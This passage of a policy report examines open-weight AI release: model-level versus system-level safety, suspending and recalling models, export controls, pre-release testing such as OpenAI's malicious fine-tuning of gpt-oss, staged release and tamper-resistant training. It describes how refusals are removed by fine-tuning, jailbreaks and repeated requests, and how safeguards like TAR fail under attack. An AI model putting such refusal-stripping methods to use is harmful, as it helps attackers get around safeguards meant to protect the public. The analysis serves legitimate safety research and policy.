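Some critics object to judging safety by testing models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a use is safe usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people into opening a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked page, which the criminal needn't show the model. A model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refused all requests to write emails.

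They make the same point about biology, where most questions a terrorist would ask are also ordinary questions in the field, and about disinformation, where accurate summaries of real news can mislead once someone adds a false context. They therefore want most defences to sit where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

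Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for synthetic child sexual abuse material, because that material is harmful whatever someone does with it. They would also still use testing to find out what attackers are becoming able to do, so that defenders have warning.

In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) agreed with many of their points but rejected the general rule. He argued that some precautions make sense inside the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either approach don't help.

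Cullen is right about the rule, and the choice should depend on how good the outside defences are. Email providers have spent decades learning to stop phishing, so it matters less if a model writes one more phishing email. Cities have no comparable defence against a new pathogen. If a model has rare knowledge that would help someone make one, withholding it may be justified even though honest biologists will sometimes be refused too.

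Open-source advocates sometimes use the argument about context to say that open and closed models should face the same rules. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that open and closed release might not differ much in safety. But the context includes how people get access to a model, and they acknowledged that hosts may have an advantage there. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account, so it can recognise misuse much more easily than a model judging one request at a time. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people.

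They added that companies had published too little to show how well this monitoring worked. Threat reports published since then have helped, but they cannot show how many groups a company missed. Narayanan and Kapoor would hold anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

### The part of the objection that holds up

Open developers cannot reasonably demand that regulators test their models only as shipped. Such a test would measure refusals that a user can remove in minutes, and it would leave out the bans that explain the difference in the invented example. Even Hedlin, who wants the American government to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models, expects them to need a different safety regime.

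Open developers find the modification standard harder to meet because their users can do more to the model, but that alone does not make the standard unfair. It becomes unfair when a regulator applies it without considering how much harm the altered model would add. A weak model with no working safeguards may be harmless, and a strong model may add little harm if people can already download an equally capable one.

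The objection does hold against rules that give hosted models credit for controls nobody has checked. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their higher capability thresholds for closed models assume effective internal governance. That assumption would have failed for Kimi K3, where a higher threshold would have rewarded Moonshot for controls that were not working.

A fair rule would give hosts the higher threshold only if their safeguards did well in tests. An assessor could send harmful requests from ordinary accounts for several weeks and record how many succeed before the host closes each account, how easily a banned user returns and how long the host takes to fix a known weakness. If the host sells fine-tuning, the assessor should test that too. A host that did badly would have to meet the threshold for open-weight models of the same capability.

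Open developers would still face the heavier burden when a model has a dangerous capability that no downloadable model yet has, because only a developer that hosts the model behind proven controls could release it and stay within the limit on expected harm.

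## Shutdown, withdrawal and recall after release

A developer that learns its model helped someone attack a hospital will want to prevent the next attack as well as report this one. It could do four different things, which lawmakers and journalists often run together under words like "shutdown" and "withdrawal":

- Patching means replacing the model, or the safeguards around it, with a corrected version.
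- Suspending access means stopping people from using the model, perhaps only for a time.
- Ending distribution means no longer offering new copies.
- Recalling copies means getting back the copies people already have, or making them unusable.

| Action | Developer that only hosts its model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Changes the model for every user at once | Can publish a corrected version, which each user may ignore |
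| Suspending access | Can switch the model off for everyone, and on again | Can suspend its own hosted service and ask other hosts to do the same |
| Ending distribution | Has no public copies to stop offering | Can delete its own listing and ask hubs to delete others |
| Recalling copies | Has nothing to recall unless someone has stolen the weights | Can ask people to delete their copies, but cannot make them |

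A patch for open weights works only if users choose to install it. A company whose medical advice tool recommends dangerous doses because of a fault in the model has good reason to install the corrected version, though it may first have to repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. A criminal has no such reason, so an open-weight developer can still do something to correct accidents but almost nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

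### Open releases that developers pulled

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2 and took them down the next day. The team said it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before release. People had already downloaded the files under a licence that allowed redistribution, and they posted copies on Hugging Face, where anyone could still get the model.

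That August the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Programs that fetched the model from that address broke, and users pointed them to a copy someone else had uploaded.

Neither company seems to have pursued the copies, so these cases don't show how much a determined developer could achieve with a government's help, though they do show how little time it would have. Fewer people could download a file as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's in a day, but any one of them could share it with others.

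### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US Commerce Department export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order did not demand a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

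Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order appeared to rest on one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models had the same abilities it exposed. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In this report's terms, it was a suspension rather than a recall, because customers had no copies to return and Anthropic could restore access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

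The episode is good evidence that a host can switch off a model quickly and completely, but weaker evidence that governments will use that power well. Anthropic's account comes from an interested party, but the government never published its reasons. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Zhipu launched the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension, which it cited as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

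Mistakenly releasing dangerous weights has longer-lasting effects than mistakenly suspending a model, because the developer cannot undo the release. Even if the June order was a mistake, Fable 5's users lost the model for only 19 days.

### What California required, and then didn't

An early draft of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, included a shutdown requirement. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the summary on LegiPlex. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open-source models worried that only closed-source developers could comply. They would have been right if the requirement had covered every copy of a model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, promised to change the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI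 Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

An amendment in June 2024 excluded models that people obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which in practice meant a standard licence open to anyone. Later text instead defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and any models and modified versions the developer controlled.

The control test is better than the licence test. If a company published a model's weights and also hosted the model, the licence test, read literally, might have excused it from having an off switch even for its own service. The control test would have required an off switch only for that service.

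That change made it possible for developers to comply with the clause, but it left out copies on other people's machines. A developer could even have reduced what it had to be able to shut down by publishing the weights and closing its own service. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons, mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

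SB 53 replaced it in 2025 and at one point was going to include a much milder duty. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described amendments that the bill's author had accepted. A large developer would have had to disclose whether it could fully shut down its model in a critical incident, but would not have had to be able to. The duty would have applied only to developers that kept control of the model, because open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

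The legislature dropped this duty before passing the bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its safety framework, and shutdown is not among them. The transparency report doesn't have to mention it either. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists many changes made to satisfy opponents, such as removing independent audits, but does not explain why the legislature dropped the shutdown duty.

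Losing the disclosure matters little for closed models, since everyone knows that a company can switch off its own servers. It would have been more useful from the exempted open-weight developers. They could have complied by writing "no", which would have given buyers and officials a plain statement that nobody could withdraw the model.

Another change was slightly worse for open developers. The July bill required a company to describe how it would monitor and respond to critical incidents, but only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The enacted law has no such limit. A large open-weight developer must therefore describe how it approaches incidents involving copies it doesn't control, even if it can only promise to issue a warning, release a corrected version and delete the listing.

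### Europe's power to request a recall

European law provides for recall. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about one, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make commitments offered there binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

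Whether an open-weight developer could comply with a request to recall a model depends on what "recall" means. The Act defines it only for AI systems, as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. If the same meaning applies to models, the developer has to try but does not have to succeed. It could publish a recall notice, offer a safer version, and ask hosts and users to delete the old one. It could also end the licence, if the licence allowed that, which would give law-abiding users another reason to comply.

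Car recalls work in much the same way. The carmaker writes to owners and offers a free repair, and some owners never bring the car in. But carmakers have lists of owners, and most owners want the repair. An open-weight developer doesn't know who has its model, and the people it most needs to reach want to keep the model as it is.

On a stricter reading, a recall counts only if the copies are gone. No open-weight developer could then comply, and the dispute would be over whether a fine is allowed, since the Act permits one only for intentional or negligent failures. The developer would argue that failing to do the impossible is neither intentional nor negligent. The Commission could reply that the developer had made it impossible by publishing the weights. The lenient reading fits the Act's definition better, and the stricter one would lead to requests that protect no one because they can't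 be carried out.

Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make a hub delete a file or a cloud company stop running a model. National authorities can order companies to withdraw AI systems that present a risk, so they could take the medical advice tool off the market even if the model inside it remained available.

### Hubs, cloud hosts and commercial users

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Once a model is public, a government would have to enforce a ban mostly through companies it can find.

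A recall order could reach model hubs most easily. Hugging Face can delete a listing and look for exact duplicates by comparing file fingerprints. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this catches only people who aren't trying to hide. An American order wouldn't bind Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, and people can share files without a hub, as they did when someone leaked Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Deletion would still make it harder for casual users to find the model and ready-made versions without refusals.

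Cloud hosts matter more for everyday use, and they can stop offering a model the same day. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different hosts, according to National Law Review. One platform doesn't represent the whole market, but these requests went through identifiable companies that a government could order to stop. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't work and paying more attention to firms that provide access to models.

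Stopping those services would not stop someone who rents a bare server, as the man in the hospital case did. Identity checks for customers who rent very large servers could make a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro harder to misuse, but they would not hinder misuse of models that fit on a laptop.

Banks, hospitals and other commercial users would mostly obey a ban, because they have auditors and reputations to protect. This would protect their customers from a faulty model, but not the people a criminal wants to harm.

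Many people therefore think a ban would restrict the wrong people. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports keeping models that fail a safety review off the market, but it quotes the reporter Tony Peng's version of this objection. He says weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article compares his argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

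The comparison with gun laws is only partly convincing. Those laws can make guns scarcer because someone has to make and smuggle each one, while a file costs almost nothing to copy. The comparison works better for the servers and paid services needed to run a large model, which remain scarce. Blocking access to them would stop some careless or poorly funded criminals.

A ban on using a released model would also stop defenders from using it. The Next Web reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, and Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. If the law had forbidden American companies to use GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have lost that option, while a criminal with a copy could still have run the model.

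### Export controls on open weights

The American government used export controls to get Fable 5 switched off, but such controls are poorly suited to published weights. An export licence determines who may receive something, and a developer who publishes weights doesn't know who receives them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, says American controls do not restrict published models because enforcement becomes impractical after release. The Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of advanced closed models, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

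In June the government could have Fable 5 shut off by sending one letter, because Anthropic controlled access to it. No letter could have switched off the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had downloaded. Export controls therefore fell more heavily on the closed company, whereas the usual complaint is that rules assuming closed deployment burden open-weight release.

A government could try to require a licence before publication. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access. In the United States, a licence requirement might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case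 they do.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". The best chokepoints are probably things people cannot copy, such as advanced chips and cloud services. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. A foreign government could restrict those sales.

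In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A listing could make a company's next model harder to train, but it would not remove the current model from computers that already have it.

The Chinese government is better placed to act, because it can stop a Chinese company before the company releases a model's weights. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. After officials proposed new export controls in the autumn, Thorbecke judged in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Moonshot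 still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

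## Testing and staging before an irreversible release

A government can sometimes stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but it cannot recover every copy once they are published. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An open-weight developer has to judge correctly before release whether its model is safe enough, while a company that hosts its model can reverse that decision later.

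### Why a permanent release needs a better test

An example with invented numbers shows why an open-weight release needs a better test than a hosted one. Two companies test equally capable models, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of missing an ability that would let criminals do serious damage every month. The first company hosts its model, notices the damage after two months and switches the model off. The second has published the weights, so criminals go on using the model for three years, until defences improve enough to stop the damage.

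The expected damage from the hosted model is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 months' worth. The expected damage from the open-weight model is 0.05 × 36, or 1.8 months' worth, eighteen times as much at the same error rate. To match the host, the second company would need a test that missed the ability only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

The difference shrinks if somebody else would soon have published an equally capable model. If they would have done so six months later, the release adds six months of damage instead of 36, and the ratio falls from 18 to 3. Wrongly holding back a harmless model is easier to correct, because the company can publish it next month, though the people who would have used it lose out in the meantime.

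The test also has to cover more than the model as shipped. After release, people can retrain the model, connect it to a web browser or write better software for directing its work. In earlier open-weight releases, developers estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor measure when anyone can remove the refusals.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

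OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, called malicious fine-tuning, in which researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

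The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely, and gave high scores for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still did about as well on general tests.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions and data. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into published protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

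For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model hacking tools and a browser but blocked sites that revealed solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and the closed o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

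The biology results show why testing the shipped version is not enough. OpenAI's released model scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline. The altered version still did worse than experts at debugging protocols, and it trailed o3 on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by one point. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

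The cyber training had little effect. The altered model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice didn't fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

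OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Second, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to the biological capability available in open models. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative capability, since OpenAI had not given the other models the same malicious training.

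### How far to trust the result

OpenAI wrote the definition of High, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release the weights. It also asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that measures AI capabilities) and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. This improved the study, for example by adding a test built from protocols that aren't available online. But the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI could have published the weights whatever they said. Özcan and colleagues complained that the release had no outside oversight, which is true of the decision but less true of the method.

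OpenAI's second reason also depended heavily on timing. At first, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, other companies published Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The model therefore looked like an advance in publicly available biological capability at the start of the assessment but not at the end, because new rivals had appeared. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of small steps could carry open models to High, and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

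The comparison group has since changed again. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 in a trial that asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. It gives an average score of 0.4 for the ten people who used Beam and 6.6 for the ten who used Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. The developers say the result is not statistically significant and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. Even a much larger trial could show only that Beam was no more dangerous than Kimi K3, which is reassuring only if publishing Kimi K3 was safe.

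Later methods may also draw more capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues list several, including larger specialist datasets, software that divides a task among several copies of a model, and further training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI declined, expecting little gain. It had some evidence for this, because none of the extra methods it tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points.

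That evidence is weaker for the long term. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a new tool can matter more than new knowledge. If gpt-oss failed at hacking because it failed to track time and stopped early, better software around it might fix some of those failures. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous with 2025 methods, but it can't be reused to justify releasing stronger models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

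### Releasing in stages

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer learn more before it publishes the weights. The developer offers hosted access first, then gives the weights to trusted testers, and publishes them last.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it will probably miss | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How people get past the safeguards, and which mistakes the model makes in ordinary use | What attackers could do by retraining the weights | Fix the model or switch it off |
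| Weights for trusted testers | How dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning or with new tools | Methods the testers don't think of | Cancel publication, unless someone has leaked the weights |
| Public weights | How people modify the model in practice | Most private use | Issue warnings and improve the next model |

The hosted stage is the only one in which the developer can watch large numbers of strangers use the model and still cut off their access. Someone who wants code to attack a hospital might try the hosted version, and those attempts would show the developer what such people ask for. But a patient attacker could wait for the weights, so seeing little misuse during the hosted stage doesn't prove that few people want to misuse the model.

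Trusted testers can fine-tune a model before release to see how dangerous it can become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and unlike OpenAI they have no product to launch. Giving them the weights is risky because a single leak has the same effect as publication. The developer can reduce that risk by letting them fine-tune the model on the developer's computers.

Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights in July 2026, but the interval was too short to be much of a safeguard. The hosted launch on 16 July came only eleven days before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for publishing the weights. UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The agencies ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The assessment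 did not cover biology or what the model could do after fine-tuning.

The interval was seven working days, while the European Code treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. Moonshot had also promised a release date before it could have known what the agencies would find. The safeguards failed in the agencies' tests, and Moonshot published the weights anyway, as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports. That may have been defensible, since Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. But a hosted stage can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to postpone the next stage. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI did postpone gpt-oss in 2025, citing safety concerns.

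### Tiers, where some models never reach the last stage

Under staged release, every model may eventually become public. *Beyond the Binary* instead proposes tiers of openness based on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models, including many existing ones, open to everyone. The weights of a model that exceeded a set risk threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without getting its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

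The proposal borrows from medical research. UK Biobank, for example, gives health data only to approved researchers, who must meet security standards. The comparison helps in deciding whom to trust, but stolen weights could be far more useful to a criminal than stolen health records. The tier for approved researchers would therefore need strict security for the models it was designed to cover.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They favour the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence for them. They consider formal international standards better still, but expect those to take too long.

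Some argue that letting companies set their own risk thresholds has produced inconsistent results. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. General benchmarks don't measure this weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether it was, because Anthropic had not disclosed the specific tests and thresholds behind its warning.

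The scheme still lacks thresholds, which are the hardest part to set. It also costs money, since somebody has to check credentials and run the sandboxes. It protects the public only if foreign competitors take part too.

### What developers and governments tested in 2026

Published tests of recent open-weight models vary widely, and most of those below provide little evidence about what a model could do after an attacker modified it.

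| Model | Who ran the tests | What they measured | Version they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI and SecureBio | Biological and cyber capability, refusals | As shipped and after malicious fine-tuning |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Cyber capability, safeguards | Hosted, before Moonshot published the weights |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Chemical and biological capability, resistance to manipulation | Meta's card mentions no malicious fine-tuning |
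| K2-Horizon | Its developers | Responses to unsafe requests, behaviour when using tools | As shipped |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI and CAISI | Capability, refusals of cyber tasks | With refusals, which AISI overcame by repeating requests |

Moonshot's own testing of Kimi K3 was hard to judge at launch. The company said then that a later technical report would give details of its evaluation, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* indicates that the report came out after the government assessment. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K3 lists the properties of its testing data as "Undisclosed".

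Meta published more about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026 that runs on a good home computer. In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta said its safety framework did not require an assessment because Glimmer was generally weaker than its larger Muse Spark model. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway as a precaution and rated the risk moderate or lower. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on each of six chemistry and biology benchmarks.

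That comparison leaves out how much easier Glimmer is to run. A criminal who can't afford a server for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters might be able to run Glimmer. Meta's better evidence is the comparison with Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size that people could already download and that beat Glimmer on four of the six benchmarks.

Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber risk rating from Muse Spark's, on the grounds that Glimmer is weaker, instead of testing Glimmer directly. This avoids an expensive assessment of a small model, and it is reasonable if the test of the larger model allowed for what outsiders could do with the weights. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says the company usually tests a version without safeguards, which accounts for outsiders removing the model's refusals. It also says Meta designs its tests around how it will deploy a model, so Muse Spark's rating doesn't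 necessarily cover what people could do by retraining Glimmer.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes unusually broad safety tests for a family of open-source models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. Each model answered 88 sets of safety questions, and the developers also ran 311 tasks in which the models used browsers, files and other tools. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the same tests for comparison. The results should help a business choose a model that behaves well in its product, but they are much less relevant to an attacker, who would begin by training the good behaviour away.

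In government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. This estimate is more informative about misuse than any refusal rate, because attackers can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can make up eight months of progress. However, it doesn't show how much specialist training would improve the model in one dangerous field.

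### Which later duties a test can replace

Testing before release can replace some, but not all, of the duties that depend on continuing control of the model. The strongest example is the duty to keep safeguards working. If a model stays below the limit on dangerous capability even after testers have removed its refusals and trained it to do harm, its safety against that danger doesn't depend on the refusals, so it matters little that the developer can't repair them on other people's machines.

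Testing before release can also partly substitute for recall. Lawmakers want the power to recall a model in case it turns out to be too dangerous, and a good test makes it less likely that such a model is released. Because a test can't rule this out, the limit for an open release should leave a margin for methods that nobody has tried yet.

Monitoring helps developers learn what a model can do and catch people who misuse it, such as someone attacking a hospital. Testing before release can show much of what the model can do, but it can't catch misuse. Incident reporting is still needed because the reports may reveal something the tests missed. Developers should also still have to publish fixes, because businesses will install them.

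Meta's framework contains a useful starting point for a rule. Meta promises to update its published risk assessment if it changes a model from closed to open release, which treats publication of the weights as a new decision even when the model is the same. A law could go further and require a developer, before it publishes the weights of a model above a set level of capability, to:

1. test the most dangerous version that a well-funded outsider could make by removing refusals, training on specialist data and adding tools;
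2. compare that version with models people can already download, and with a fixed limit on dangerous capability;
3. give an independent evaluator access to the weights for at least 20 working days, and publish a summary of the findings;
4. withhold the weights if the altered model exceeds the limit, after allowing a margin for better methods;
5. repeat the test every year on its own copy, and warn the authorities if the result has become materially worse.

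The law could then exempt a developer who has done this from monitoring requests to copies it doesn't control and from retrieving those copies. The fixed limit would stop small increases in risk from adding up, and the comparison with existing models would let officials make an exception where blocking a release would achieve nothing.

The first requirement would be expensive if regulators assumed, as OpenAI did, an attacker with a computing budget in the millions. A small company might be unable to pay for the test even if its model were harmless. A public body such as AISI could run the test for it, or the company could rely on results from a stronger model that others had already retrained and tested in the same way. The yearly retest would come too late to withdraw a dangerous model, but hospitals could use the warning to repair their software before more attackers learned the new method.

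## Safeguards built into the weights

If a developer tests the most dangerous version of its model that outsiders could make and finds that this version would help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could keep the weights private. It could also try to change the model so that retraining no longer brings out the dangerous ability, then publish the changed model. Such a safeguard is part of every copy and needs no accounts, filters or logs.

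Refusal training also travels with the weights, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and users can remove the refusals in minutes. Researchers have therefore tried to deal with the knowledge itself:

- Unlearning removes knowledge from a model that already has it.
- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it.
- Tamper-resistant training alters a finished model to make the knowledge hard to teach back.

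Unlearning alone has a poor record. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested an unlearning method, RMU, that cut a model's score on biosecurity questions from 70.5 per cent to 31.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25. After fine-tuning attacks, the score rose back to 64.9 per cent on average, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

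### Training a model against simulated attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a tamper-resistant method, TAR, which rehearses the attack during training. They took Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, applied a simple form of unlearning, and then repeated this cycle 750 times:

1. Attack the model by fine-tuning it on dangerous material for 64 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.
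2. Measure how much of the knowledge the attacked version has recovered.
3. Return to the version from before the attack, and adjust its weights so that a similar attack would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's handling of harmless text as close as possible to what it was.

When the second step rewarded wrong predictions by the attacked version, the model resisted only the first few steps of an attack. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word instead eventually led the model to resist the whole simulated attack.

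They then tried up to 26 attacks in each subject, most of them 500 steps long. To test what the model retained, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous.

| Subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR, before attack | Score with TAR, average after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
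| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR held up far better than unlearning alone, but the model lost almost 11 percentage points of general knowledge on average. Few developers would accept that loss in a model that has to compete. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model.

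Four months later, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues questioned whether such defences last, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They noted that policymakers were looking for ways to hold developers liable for downstream harm, which would make durable safeguards more valuable, but warned against relying too heavily on existing methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi's re-test of TAR and one other found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks. TAR also made the model less fluent and damaged abilities it should have left intact.

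*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a later method, SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both susceptible to simple attacks. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning at most. They suggest that training against a wider range of attacks might help, since each existing method trains against only a narrow class. But there may be limits to how deeply any later training can suppress what a model has already learned.

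### Leaving the biology out of the training text

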